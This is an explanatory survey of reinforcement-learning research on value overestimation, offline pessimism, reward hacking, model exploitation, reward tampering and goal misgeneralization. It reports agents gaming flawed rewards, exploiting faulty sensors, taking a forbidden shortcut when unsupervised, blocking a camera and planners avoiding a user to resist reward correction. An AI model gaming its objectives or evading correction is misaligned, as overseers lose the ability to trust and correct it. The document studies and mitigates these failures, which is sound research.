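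Double Q-learning removes the bias in this example if its two sets of estimates have independent errors. TD3, an actor-critic method for continuous control, trains two critics and uses the lower of their values. In this example, its average error becomes −0.25 if the first critic picks the action. In practice both critics learn from much the same data and share some errors, so neither correction is exact.

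Pessimistic methods subtract a penalty that grows with uncertainty. As *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) explains, an option with very few samples can look best by luck, so it is safer to choose by a lower confidence bound. Suppose one action has averaged 0.8 over 1,000 tries and another has paid 1 on both of its two tries. With a penalty of 1/√n for *n* tries, the first scores 0.77 and the second 0.29. Pessimistic value iteration, which *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes, applies such a penalty at every update:

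Q(s, a) = r̂(s, a) + E[V(s′)] − Γ(s, a)

Here r̂ is the estimated reward, the expectation uses estimated transitions, and Γ is the penalty. Bootstrapping then propagates the penalty, along with value, back to earlier states.

Monte Carlo returns contain no learned values, so they lack this error. A Monte Carlo learner can still overestimate an action that happened to yield high returns in a few tries, but this overestimate does not enter the targets for earlier states. *Adaptive Temporal-Difference Learning for Policy Evaluation with Per-State Uncertainty Estimates* (2019) similarly argues that approximation errors that leak from one state to another have little further effect under Monte Carlo updates.

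Summing many rewards makes the learning target noisier. If each of 100 rewards independently varies by 1 in either direction, their sum has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 1 for the single reward in a one-step target. TD learning avoids much of this noise, but *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, warns that it may diverge when a nonlinear function, such as a neural network, represents the values.

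### Telling a value error from a reward hack

Comparing the return the agent predicts, the proxy return it collects and the true return helps to separate reward hacking from chasing an overestimate. In a typical reward hack, the agent predicts and collects a high proxy return, while the true return is low. An agent that chases an overestimate also predicts a high return, but the proxy return falls short of the prediction, and the true return is low too.

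Low proxy return has other causes. In Jueng's gridworld, for example, agents that explored too little settled for a pit worth less than the goal. A critic can also estimate values poorly in situations unlike those it was trained on, and a search over subgoals can select an overvalued one.

Correcting overestimated values does not fix a flawed reward. In the boat race, a learner with more accurate values might waste less time on detours and reach the lagoon sooner.

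An agent that keeps acting in its environment can discover many of its overestimates by trying the actions and getting less reward than it predicted. An offline reinforcement learning agent cannot do this because it learns from a fixed set of recordings. Many offline methods are therefore pessimistic about anything the recordings do not cover, and this pessimism affects how they respond to a wrong reward.

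### Good behavior from wrong rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced every reward in standard datasets with zero, a random number from 0 to 1, or the negative of the true reward. They then trained about 16,000 agents with five offline algorithms.

One task, hopper, was to make a simulated one-legged robot move forward quickly without falling. The table gives true scores on medium-quality recordings, on a scale where an expert scores about 100. The recorded behavior scored 44.3, and an agent that only imitated it scored 53.3.

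| Algorithm | True reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| PSPI | 94.5 | 88.4 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
| IQL | 57.4 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| CQL | 85.0 | 55.0 | 36.9 | 89.0 |
| Decision transformer | 62.4 | 63.5 | 63.3 | 62.6 |

ATAC and PSPI, the two algorithms with provable pessimism, did well whatever the reward. ATAC trained on the negated reward kept the hopper upright for an average of 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457 in the recordings.

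To illustrate how this can happen, suppose the negated reward is −1 for every step the hopper stays up, and γ = 0.99. Hopping forever returns −100, while falling at once returns about −1, so an online learner should learn to fall. But Li and colleagues had removed the falls from the recordings. If an offline learner values anything unrecorded at −200, it will keep hopping. ATAC's settings allowed value targets as low as twice the return from receiving the worst reward forever, which is −200 in this example.

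In this dataset, the hopper's longest episodes also covered the most ground, and scores were almost proportional to episode length. Staying upright was therefore enough for a high score, which would not be the case if the recordings showed a hopper standing still. Li and colleagues call this link between length and score a positive data bias, and they call the agent's tendency to stay close to the recorded data a survival instinct.

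They proved that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves a constrained problem:

maximize the return under the recorded reward, while staying within the data

The error in the reward does little harm if every policy that solves this problem, for any of the wrong rewards considered, is also nearly optimal under the true reward. The proof assumes that the data cover what an optimal policy would do, but the data need not come from an expert.

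In a small gridworld with a key to reach and lava to avoid, pessimistic value iteration learned to reach the key under all three wrong rewards, while imitation failed. An imitator can copy a recorded action at every step and still arrive where the recordings stop, so staying within the data requires looking ahead. Value iteration did this by propagating the low value of cut-off episodes back to the moves that led to the cutoff. Ordinary Q-learning spreads overestimates backward in the same way.

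The decision transformer predicts recorded actions from a requested return and does not bootstrap. Its scores barely changed when the reward changed, and Li and colleagues suggest this is because it does not explicitly maximize return. Its stability is therefore weak evidence of how a Monte Carlo learner that does maximize return would behave.

### Where the survival instinct fails

The effect depends heavily on the data. HalfCheetah, a running robot, cannot fall, and all its episodes last 1,000 steps. On a mixture of middling and expert HalfCheetah recordings that averaged 64.4, ATAC scored 91.5 with the true reward and 41.0 to 46.4 with the wrong ones. Many policies, some of them poor, could stay within those recordings. On hopper recordings from many stages of training, ATAC's score fell from 101.5 with the true reward to between 48.1 and 77.2 with the wrong ones, still far above the recorded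 average of 15.0.

More varied data can thus make an offline learner more sensitive to a wrong reward. The data might even contain the exploit. If the recordings included boats circling in the lagoon, pessimism about unrecorded behavior would not discourage an agent from circling.

The experiments also helped the learners by removing falls, the outcome that a negated reward favors. But removing falls hurt some algorithms even when the reward was correct. On medium-quality recordings of a two-legged walker, CQL scored 81.4 with the true reward, 2.1 with the true reward but no falls, and 2.0 with zero rewards. The zero-reward score therefore cannot be attributed to the reward alone. ATAC and PSPI did about as well with the true reward whether or not the falls were present.

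Li and colleagues used true scores to choose the settings for the four algorithms with adjustable pessimism, separately for each dataset and each wrong reward. A designer without access to the true reward could not choose settings this way.

Wrong rewards also worked in many robot-arm tasks. ATAC inserted a peg successfully in 82 percent of trials after training on the true reward and in 83 to 92 percent after training on wrong ones, compared with 58 percent for imitation. The researchers had set episodes to end on success, and the learners treat that final state as lasting forever, whereas failed episodes ran until the time limit. The original environment does not end episodes on success, and the researchers note that its data generally would not have the helpful bias.

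Later researchers have used the finding to check their benchmarks. *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2024) tests datasets with the same three wrong rewards, and treats a dataset as unsuitable for studying learned rewards if agents trained on the wrong ones still perform well. *Two-Step Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Actions* (2024) compares how agents that optimize a learned reward perform on that reward and on the true one. When the method restricted agents to actions that the data supported, the two measures followed the same trend during training. With less pessimistic methods, the measures sometimes moved in opposite directions, as in reward hacking.

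*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) gives rewards less weight when several value estimates disagree with one another or when simulated human raters do. Singha reports up to 93.6 percent fewer hacking incidents than with nine other methods. But the approach assumes that rewards are most wrong where uncertainty is highest. If an agent exploits the same flawed reward many times, its value estimates could come to agree closely, and disagreement among them would then no longer reduce that reward's weight.

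Pessimism can also leave a learner unable to tell a good response from a bad one. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (2026) constructs a case with one of each, where the training data are consistent with a reward function that favors the good response and with another that favors the bad one. A pessimistic learner scores each response by the lowest reward consistent with the data, so both get 0.

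### Screening experience before learning from it

Modification-Considering Value Learning, the filter that Opryshko and colleagues added to ordinary value-based learners, uses current value estimates as a defense. The learner starts with experience that contains no hacking, so its estimates should give a low score to a policy that abandons the task for an exploit. Each new transition, consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, goes through these steps:

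1. A reward model predicts the reward. If the prediction is close enough to the observed reward, the learner accepts the transition without further checks.
2. Otherwise, the program makes two copies of the learner and trains both for the same number of updates, one with the new transition and one without it.
3. It runs the two resulting policies from the same starting states and scores them with the original learner's current estimates.
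4. If the policy trained with the transition scores lower, the program discards the transition and resets the environment. Otherwise, it adds the transition to the learner's memory.

The score for a run of *n* steps is

R̂(s₀, a₀) + γR̂(s₁, a₁) + … + γⁿ⁻¹R̂(sₙ₋₁, aₙ₋₁) + γⁿQ(sₙ, aₙ)

where R̂ is the reward model. An unexpectedly large reward therefore cannot raise the score just by appearing in the new transition.

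Training the copies for many updates is essential. Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing policies before and after a single update, but this did not reliably prevent hacking. One update rarely changes what the agent does, and by the time its behavior changes, the value estimates already favor the exploit. The gridworld forecasts used between 500 and 7,500 updates, depending on the environment.

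If each score is within ε of the policy's true return, the method is guaranteed to reject any transition that would lower the forecast true return by more than 2ε, and never to reject one that would raise it by more than 2ε. The margin is 2ε because one policy's score could be ε too high and the other's ε too low.

With an exact model of the environment and the usual gridworld settings of γ = 0.95 and *n* = 30, the error bound works out as

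ε ≤ 15.7 × (largest reward error) + 0.21 × (largest value error)

Both errors are measured against the true reward, so the guarantee is of little use if the reward model has already learned the designer's mistake. The guarantee also covers one decision at a time, so small losses from many accepted transitions could add up.

Opryshko and colleagues tested the method in seven environments. They used DDQN, a deep version of Double Q-learning, in the gridworlds and TD3 for the simulated robots.

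| Environment | Base learner | Exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Box Moving | DDQN | Collect a bonus of 5 repeatedly while pushing a box the wrong way |
| Absent Supervisor | DDQN | Take the forbidden shortcut when nobody is watching |
| Tomato Watering | DDQN | Use a bucket that makes every plant look watered |
| Rocks and Diamonds | DDQN | Flip a switch that changes a rock's reward from −1 to 10 |
| Reacher | TD3 | Hold the arm's tip in a small region for 15 steps to earn 50 |
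| Ant | TD3 | Trigger a faulty sensor with hard contact at high speed |
| HalfCheetah | TD3 | Trigger a faulty sensor by running fast with the front tip low |

The screened learners did about as well as agents trained on the true reward, on average over ten seeds per environment. The ordinary learners hacked the reward, even though DDQN and TD3 both correct for overestimation.

The results depended heavily on the initial data. For the gridworlds, the researchers collected it in versions without the exploit. For the robots, random movement was enough, because it rarely triggered the bonus. Without pretraining on this data, the screened learner in Box Moving did no better than DDQN, but 300 pretraining steps were enough for every seed to avoid the hack.

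The researchers also tried an even simpler method, in which they froze the reward model after pretraining and let the agent learn from its predictions with no screening. True performance matched that of agents trained on the true reward in five of the seven environments. Performance collapsed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten seeds did worse than the worst agent trained on the true reward. In one Ant run, the agent exploited the frozen model's errors, and the predicted return rose far above any achievable true return.

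Screening was less reliable when the grid had ten supervisors instead of one, a purely visual change. In Tomato Watering, it worked only because the program scored policies with a model that knew which plants were really wet. On the simulated robots, it made training 1.8 to 4.2 times slower. Opryshko and colleagues also say that screening would not fix CoastRunners if the reward model had learned to value the items the boat collects.

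### What a direct test would need

These experiments changed the reward, the data or the filter, but none compared TD with Monte Carlo targets under the same flawed reward. A direct test would be to train one group of PPO agents with λ = 0 and another with λ = 1, giving both the same flawed reward, networks and exploration rules. Camera Dropbox lacked this comparison. Each batch would have to contain only whole episodes, because PPO normally bootstraps where a batch cuts an episode short, and λ = 1 would then not give true Monte Carlo returns.

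Researchers would also have to distinguish how easily each group finds an exploit from how it assigns credit to the exploit once found. They could start both groups with the same recorded example of the exploit, run other groups without it, and vary the number of steps the exploit requires. Training both kinds of learner on the true reward too would show how much of any gap comes from general learning ability. Logging predicted, proxy and true returns throughout would show whether the TD group was exploiting the flawed reward or errors in its own value estimates. Researchers could add a TD group with a more pessimistic critic to test whether overestimation explained the difference.

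No published study seems to have compared credit-assignment methods on value functions trained with wrong rewards. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) compares TD with Monte Carlo targets for training a model to predict whether a robot will succeed, but it does not involve a flawed reward. The two targets have the same average, and TD gave predictions that followed the robot's progress more consistently.

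Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, compared hacking rates for five algorithms. Among 2,156 episodes that experts had labeled, A3C had the highest rate, at 26.4 percent, and SAC the lowest, at 17.8 percent. Shihab and colleagues attribute the gap to A3C's aggressive exploration and SAC's more conservative updates. The algorithms differ in too many ways for the comparison to isolate the effect of credit assignment, and all five normally bootstrap. The tasks may also matter, because SAC was designed for continuous control, where the hacking rate was 16.2 percent, compared with 28.7 percent in Atari games.

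The traffic and pandemic simulations for which Pan and colleagues wrote flawed rewards would be good places to run the missing test of whether λ changes how agents exploit such rewards. Their agents already used PPO, so researchers could vary λ without changing the algorithm.

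## Planning and subgoal methods, which can value routes never tried

A trial-and-error learner usually has to reach an exploit before it can learn to prefer it. In the earlier fork example, an agent exploring at random completes the twelve-move exploit about once in 4,096 attempts. A planner with an accurate model of the moves and rewards could search twelve moves ahead and choose the exploit on its first attempt. An agent that joins subgoals could also find it early if it had already valued both halves of the route.

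One-step TD learning can combine separate episodes too, but it carries value back one step at a time and only along transitions the agent has experienced. A learned model can also predict transitions the agent has never seen.

Discovering a hack early gives developers less time to react. They can often correct a reward after watching an agent find a hack by chance, but a planner might carry out the whole hack on its first try. However, the value of an untried route is only a prediction, and if it is wrong, the agent may give up a good route for one that doesn't work.

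### Exploiting an imperfect model

Suppose a delivery robot can cross either a bridge or a frozen pond. Crossing the bridge earns an average return of 0.8. The robot's model predicts 0.9 for the pond, but the real ice often breaks, and the true average is 0.4. The planner sends the robot onto the pond, even though the reward correctly favors the bridge.

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls this model exploitation. Its definition copies Skalse and colleagues' definition of hackable rewards, with two models of the environment in place of two rewards. Let J(π) be a policy's real expected return and Ĵ(π) the return that the learned model predicts. The model is exploitable if the available policies include two, π and π′, such that

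J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′)

The paper proves that exploitation is almost unavoidable when the set of policies contains an open set. In that case, unless one of two models gives every policy the same return, the models either rank all the policies identically or put some pair in opposite orders. They cannot differ only in that one ties policies the other separates. As with hackability, restricting the agent to nearly optimal or nearly deterministic policies does not help.

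Skalse and colleagues' proof does not apply here, because a policy's return is linear in the rewards but not in the transition probabilities, whose effects compound at each step. The new proof compares the direction of policy change that most increases the real return with the direction that most increases the predicted return. If the directions differ for any policy, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, and if they agree for every policy, both returns rank policies identically. The same argument also proves the earlier theorem about rewards.

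Finite sets of policies offer less protection against model exploitation than against reward hacking. Skalse and colleagues showed that a finite set always allows some unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward. The 2026 paper adds a missing condition to that theorem, that the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line, and shows that the corrected conditions do not guarantee an unexploitable model.

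Every case of model exploitation can be recast as a case of reward hacking. Let F(π) be the list of a policy's discounted visit counts in the real environment, and define a new reward

R′ = F(π′) − F(π)

Under R′, the policy π′ beats π by the sum of the squared differences between their counts, which is positive. Under the original reward, π is really better, so the two rewards rank the policies in opposite orders. For the robot, R′ would reward steps on the ice and penalize steps on the bridge. The translation is only formal, since the proof constructs R′ for one pair of policies, and rewriting the robot's reward would not improve its predictions about ice.

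The reverse translation can fail. Suppose one reward function gives 1 for each press of a left button and another gives 1 for each press of a right button. They rank "always press left" and "always press right" in opposite orders. But no mistake about what happens next could reverse either ranking, because each reward depends only on which button is pressed. More generally, a perfect model does not repair a flawed reward. In the fork, it would make a planner reach the exploit more reliably.

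### How far ahead a planner can safely look

Small reversals may not matter in practice, so *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* also defines a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if reality favors one policy by more than ε while the model favors another by more than ε. Let rewards lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error in the probability that the model gives to any set of next states, after any action in any state. The model is not ε-exploitable if

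1/(1 − γ) ≤ ½[1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)]

The left side is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps over which rewards still carry much weight, which is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The right side is the safe horizon. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.01, it equals ½(2 + √400), or 11, which allows γ up to about 0.909. To plan with γ = 0.99 at the same tolerance, the designer would need a model with a maximum error of about 0.0001.

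A fixed tolerance is stricter at a longer horizon because returns can be larger. But the requirement tightens even if the tolerance grows with the horizon. If ε is a tenth of the highest possible return, the largest error allowed falls from about 1.2 percent at γ = 0.9 to about 0.11 percent at γ = 0.99.

The bound is the best possible in the worst case, so a particular model may be safe at much longer horizons. It is also hard to apply because δ depends on the single worst prediction, perhaps in a state the agent has never visited, and developers can rarely measure that for a learned model. If the model is completely wrong about one action, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, however accurate the other predictions are.

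The theorem also does not cover errors in the reward. A planner that stays within its safe horizon can still carry out any reward hack that yields reward within that horizon. MONA shortens the horizon to remove the incentive for hacks whose reward comes later, whereas here a short horizon limits the effect of wrong predictions.

An inaccurate model can justify a shorter horizon even if the designer cares about distant rewards. Nan Jiang and colleagues proved a version of this in 2015, which Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues (2022), in *POMRL*, restate. Suppose the designer judges the agent with a discount factor γ₀ but the agent plans with a smaller γ. For rewards between 0 and 1, the return lost by planning in the learned model is, with high probability, at most

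(γ₀ − γ)/[(1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)] + 2γ/(1 − γ)² × sampling error

The first term is the loss from weighting distant rewards too little. The second is the loss from the model's errors, and it includes a sampling error that shrinks roughly in proportion to the inverse square root of the number of samples. If γ₀ is 0.99, lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.9 raises the first term from 0 to 90 but cuts the multiplier on the sampling error from 19,800 to 180. These numbers are too loose to guide the choice of γ, since no policy can lose more than 100.

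Khetarpal and colleagues reproduced the 2015 result in a random environment with ten states and two actions. They gave the planner 5, 10, 20 or 50 samples of each action in each state. With more samples, the planner lost less return and the best γ was higher.

Both the theorem and the experiment assume a correct reward. If the reward is flawed, lengthening the horizon as the model improves could bring a distant exploit within range. The agent would then score higher on the proxy reward and lower on the true one. These experiments did not test this prediction.

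### Rewards for states that cannot exist

A planner can also fail because its model predicts states for which the reward has no meaning. *Learning the Reward Function for a Misspecified Model* (Talvitie, 2018) illustrates this with a simple shooting game. The agent loses 1 point per shot and gains 10 for an ordinary hit or 20 for a bullseye. The learned model predicts each pixel from a patch of the previous image. The patch is too small to show both a target and the bullet beneath it, so the model sometimes predicts a garbled picture of an explosion that could never appear in the game.

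More data from the game cannot determine the right reward for a picture that will never appear in it. A reward function that is correct in every state the game can reach might still assign that picture any value, so a planner searching for high rewards could aim for it.

Talvitie's remedy runs the model and the real game side by side with the same actions. The reward model learns to predict the real reward from the state the flawed model predicted, so it can learn that the model's distorted image of a bullseye is worth 20. In experiments, this produced good plans from a flawed model, while ordinary reward learning and even perfect reward functions could lead to catastrophic failure. The theoretical guarantee holds only for deterministic environments. Because the remedy trains the reward model to match the game's actual rewards, it would also reproduce any mistake in the designer's scoring.

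### Wider searches against a learned score

Language models can search while answering a question, using a learned score in place of a reward. Beam search keeps a few partial answers, extends each in several ways, scores the results and keeps the best. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (Dalal, Hallak and colleagues, 2026) studies how wide such a search should be.

They assume that one candidate is right and the others are wrong, with a gap of Δ in their true quality, and that each score contains an independent random error with standard deviation σ. Among *n* candidates, the best-scoring wrong one gets an average boost of about

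σ√(2 ln(n − 1))

This is the same overestimation that arises when Q-learning takes the maximum over noisy values. By their calculation, search should help as long as the boost is smaller than the quality gap, which means

n ≤ 1 + exp(Δ²/2σ²)

In this version of beam search, a width of *k* produces k² candidates at each step. If Δ/σ is 1, the limit is about 2.6 candidates, so search doesn't help at any width. A ratio of 2.33 allows about 16 candidates, or a width of 4, and a ratio of 3 allows a width of 9, so small improvements in the scorer permit much wider searches.

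The researchers tested three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions in ten subjects. One scorer was the model's own perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model. The other was a process reward model, a separate model trained to score each step of the reasoning. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Perplexity, width 1 | Perplexity, width 4 | Process reward model, width 1 | Process reward model, width 4 |
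|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 71.3 | 71.4 | 71.7 | 75.1 |
| Llama | 59.7 | 54.3 | 59.2 | 65.4 |
| Mistral | 42.4 | 38.5 | 42.3 | 51.2 |

Wider search with perplexity as the scorer lowered accuracy for two models, though the drops were not much larger than the uncertainty in the results. With the process reward model, the better scorer, all three models were most accurate at width 4, the widest setting tested, so the experiment did not find the width at which wider search begins to lower accuracy. Dalal and colleagues did not measure Δ or σ directly, so their results support the general pattern but not the exact formula.

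On the 25 questions examined where the single-sample method was right and the width-4 search was wrong, the search's answers consistently scored higher. This fits the theory, but a wider search selects for high scores, so its answers would tend to score higher whether or not they were right.

If scoring errors are random and independent, the search benefits from a different one each time. A systematic flaw, such as a scorer always overrating confident-sounding answers, would create a repeatable exploit, and a wider search would probably find it more often. Deeper tree search with learned values can also make a reinforcement-learning agent perform worse, according to a 2021 finding that Dalal and colleagues cite from their own work.

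Search can go wrong even when the scores contain no errors. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (2025) gives examples in which beam search with exact values does much worse than a suitable method of random sampling. The values in one example are averages over the ways a reference model might continue. If every continuation of one opening is worth 0.6, while half the continuations of another are worth 1 and half 0, a search that keeps only the opening with the higher average will discard the one that leads to the best answer. The search would keep the right opening if the score measured the best result achievable from each.

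### Planners that judge the future by today's reward

Planning also makes possible a defense against one kind of reward hacking. An agent that can edit the program that computes its reward may learn to make the program pay more. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, analyze a solution that Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed. The planner predicts future states and scores all of them with its current reward function, even if its actions would change that function. Let θₜ be the function's settings at step *t*. An ordinary agent at step *k* maximizes

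R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ₊₁) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ₊₂) + …

whereas this planner maximizes

R(sₖ₊₁; θₖ) + R(sₖ₊₂; θₖ) + …

In one example, an agent on a grid pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The designer wants diamonds, but the reward function initially gives 1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond. The agent can flip either sign by stepping on certain tiles. If it visits the user, the user sets both signs correctly.

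Suppose the grid has two rocks and one diamond. An ordinary agent does best by making both signs positive and delivering everything, for a reward of 3 per step. The current reward function gives that outcome only 2 − 1 = 1, but gives 2 for delivering the rocks alone. A planner that uses the current function therefore has no reason to flip the sign for diamonds.

But the planner may have a reason to resist correction. If it accounts for how a visit to the user will change its later behavior, it will avoid the user and keep gathering rocks. To remove this incentive, the planner must choose each action as if it will always act on its current reward function, even though it won't. Everitt and colleagues show that such a planner has no incentive to change the function or to protect it. In the grid, it doesn't avoid the user, so the user corrects the reward and the planner ends up gathering diamonds.

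The proof assumes that rewards depend only on the state of the world and that the function's settings do not affect the world directly. The second assumption would fail if, for example, other people could inspect the settings and cooperated only with an agent whose goals they liked. Everitt and colleagues also suggest that some forms of Sarsa may naturally take changes to their reward function into account, while Q-learning may ignore them. This matches how the two methods respond to interruptions.

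Judging the future by the current reward function changes the objective, and it works only against tampering with that function. The boat in the lagoon exploits its reward function without altering it, so a planner of this kind would circle there too. An agent might also give the function misleading input, as in another version of the grid, where the agent can attach pictures of diamonds to its own camera. Everitt and colleagues analyze Bill Hibbard's proposal to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world rather than from the camera image. This could work because an agent that predicts well needs to keep track of where the real diamonds are, but the reward function must interpret those beliefs correctly.

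All of this is theory about incentives. There seems to be no direct comparison of planners and model-free learners trained on the same flawed reward. The closest is Camera Dropbox, where, at the full horizon, model-based value iteration and model-free PPO both learned to block the camera.

### Joining short routes

Divide-and-conquer value learning needs no model of the environment. It relies on the fact that going from *s* to *g* by way of *w* can't take fewer steps than the shortest route from *s* to *g*. Since each step multiplies the value by γ, the best values satisfy

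V(s, g) ≥ V(s, w) × V(w, g)

The two sides are equal when *w* lies on a shortest route, so Park and colleagues' transitive RL looks for the subgoal with the largest product. The updates start from known values of 1 if the agent is already at the goal and γ if the goal is one step away. With ideal subgoals, a 3,000-step route takes 12 rounds of updates, compared with about 3,000 for one-step TD.

In practice, the program picks a random subgoal from the same recorded trajectory as the start and the goal. To approximate the maximum, it can penalize underestimates more heavily than overestimates, which pulls the estimate toward the better subgoals. Choosing subgoals from anywhere in the data made performance substantially worse. But keeping them within one trajectory means the update never directly joins pieces of different recordings. The neural network may still generalize to new routes, but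 only the ideal rule is certain to value them.

Park and colleagues compared this rule with TD and Monte Carlo learning on tasks that can take up to 3,000 steps. A simulated humanoid had to cross a giant maze, and a robot arm had to press buttons to solve a puzzle on two sizes of board. All the agents learned from recordings. Apart from the learning method, the only setting the researchers varied was how closely each policy had to follow the recorded behavior, which they tuned for each method and task. The table shows average success rates.

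| Task | One-step TD | Monte Carlo | Transitive RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid maze | 3% | 79% | 79% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 5 buttons | 19% | 47% | 97% |
| Puzzle, 4 × 6 buttons | 13% | 37% | 51% |

TD learning with *n*-step returns could match transitive RL, but only when the researchers chose the best *n* for each task. Controlled comparisons of credit-assignment methods like this one are missing for flawed rewards. The reward in this comparison was for reaching the goal, which was what the designers wanted, so the results measure capability, not reward hacking.

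An invented example shows how joining segments could go wrong. Let γ = 0.99, and suppose a route consists of two 100-step segments. Each segment is worth 0.366, so the 200-step route is worth 0.134. If the network misjudges one segment as 10 steps long, it values that segment at 0.904 and the route at 0.331, as if the route took 110 steps. The agent would then prefer this route to a real 150-step route worth 0.221. Every longer route through the misjudged segment would be overvalued by the same factor of about 2.5, and a search for the best subgoal would tend to select such routes.

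This is an error in the value function, because the agent predicts a return of 0.331 and collects 0.134. But if the segment actually takes 10 steps, because the robot can squeeze through a gap that the designer meant to close, then 0.331 is correct and the agent has found a real exploit. Judging from the update rule rather than from experiments, transitive RL would probably adopt the exploit sooner than one-step TD, because joining should quickly raise the value of every route that uses the gap.

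### Adding one-step targets to the joined routes

Transitive RL assumes that an action always has the same result. In September 2026, Chowdhury, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *GTRL*, showed what happens if this assumption fails. In their example, an action leads with equal probability to state A, one step from the goal, or to state B, ten steps from it. With γ = 0.99, its true value is

½γ² + ½γ¹¹ = 0.938

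Transitive RL gives it a value of γ², or 0.980, because the rule treats a lucky jump to A as one the agent can make at will. More data doesn't remove the error. If B were a dead end, the error would be much larger, because the true value would be 0.490 but transitive RL would still learn 0.980. The agent would choose the gamble over a certain 20-step route worth 0.818.

Chowdhury and colleagues fix this by adding a one-step TD target, which averages over the outcomes that follow an action. If the state and goal lie on the same recorded trajectory, the learner uses the larger of the TD target and the joined value. If they come from different trajectories, the learner uses the TD target alone, whereas transitive RL would have no target. The method also reduces the weight of goals that were reachable mainly because of a lucky outcome.

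On four mazes with random teleporters, the new method succeeded in 42.2 percent of trials on average, compared with 32.5 percent for transitive RL. On ten standard deterministic tasks, the averages were 72.7 and 55.2 percent. The gap was largest on five tasks where agents had to combine short recordings, sometimes as many as eight, to reach a goal. There the new method averaged 35.2 percent and transitive RL 9.8 percent. On one of these five tasks, however, another method that builds the triangle inequality into its network reached 84 percent, while none of the others, including the new one, passed 34 percent.

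The tasks with short recordings offer the most direct evidence that an agent can find a route absent from its data. Researchers could adapt them to study reward hacking by putting the first half of a forbidden shortcut in some recordings and the second half in others, but no recording would contain both. Monte Carlo learning and transitive RL should usually miss the shortcut, while the method of Chowdhury and colleagues should find it more often. One-step TD could find it in principle, but it averaged only 9.2 percent on the existing tasks, so it might miss the shortcut just because it performs poorly on this kind of task.

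### Agents paid for reaching subgoals

*Hierarchical Soft Actor-Critic for Sparse-Reward Long-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a hierarchical design in which the upper-level policy chooses a new subgoal every *K* steps. The lower level receives a reward for getting closer to the subgoal, while the upper level learns from the task reward collected during those steps. *Hieros* (2023) notes that designers often add the subgoal reward to the task reward, so the lower level learns from both.

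The subgoal reward is a second proxy, and the agent might exploit it separately. Suppose the lower level earns more reward the smaller its straight-line distance to the subgoal, and a wall stands in the way. If the route around the wall takes more than *K* steps, the lower level may earn the most reward by pressing against the wall. The upper level can learn to stop choosing that subgoal, because the task reward will be low.

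A flawed task reward would create a different problem. In Camera Dropbox, the upper level could learn to choose "put a box in front of the camera" as a subgoal because more task reward follows. The lower level would get its own reward for placing the box, even if it learned nothing about what happened afterward. Limiting only the lower level's horizon would therefore not remove the whole agent's incentive to hack the reward. This is also a prediction, because there seem to be no published tests of reward hacking in hierarchical agents.

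Training on missed subgoals might teach an agent to repeat accidental exploits. The lower level often fails to reach its subgoal, especially early in training. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Hindsight* (2018) therefore trains the upper level as if it had chosen the state that the lower level reached. The upper level can then learn from failures without waiting for the lower level to improve. But if a boat rewarded for hitting targets was sent toward the finish line and drifted into a lagoon full of targets, this method would record the lagoon as the chosen subgoal. The upper level could then learn to choose the lagoon deliberately.

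Dividing a task into short segments can also hide delayed penalties. *Horizon Reduction as Information Loss in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Nidadala and Guthi, 2026) describes an environment in which each greedy action earns 1, but taking even one triggers a large penalty at the end. With eleven chances to be greedy and a penalty of 20, a consistently greedy agent finishes with −9 and a patient one with 0. A learner that counts only the first eleven rewards calculates 11 for the greedy agent and 0 for the patient one, so more data will not correct its choice.

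Nidadala and Guthi write that hierarchical methods may also lose information in this way. The risk depends on how the upper level learns. If it trains only on isolated segments, it can miss the penalty entirely. If it adds an estimate of later rewards to each segment, and can observe whether a penalty is due, it can still learn to wait.

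## Goal misgeneralization in actors, critics and planners

Goal misgeneralization can occur without an error in the reward, the value estimates or the model, where most of the failures described so far began. The boat that learned to steer toward a lighthouse earned the same reward for reaching it as for crossing the finish line on every training course. Full returns, TD targets and searches in a model all add up the same rewards, so the agent can't learn from any of them which goal the designer intended.

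An agent with a separate table entry for every state would not make this mistake, because it would have no entries for a new course and would wander. A neural network applies what it has learned to the new course through the features it represents, which might be the line or the lighthouse. A credit-assignment method can therefore influence the goal only by changing those features, either directly or through the experience the agent collects while learning.

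### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this in CoinRun, a platform game. The agent starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles, and its only reward is 10 for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, next to a wall. The researchers trained agents with PPO, typically for 200 million steps on 100,000 generated levels, and then moved the coin to random places.

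The agents still avoided the obstacles, but they mostly ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They collected it only slightly more often than they would have by accident if it had been invisible. Placing the coin randomly in just 2 percent of training levels made agents much more likely to pursue it.

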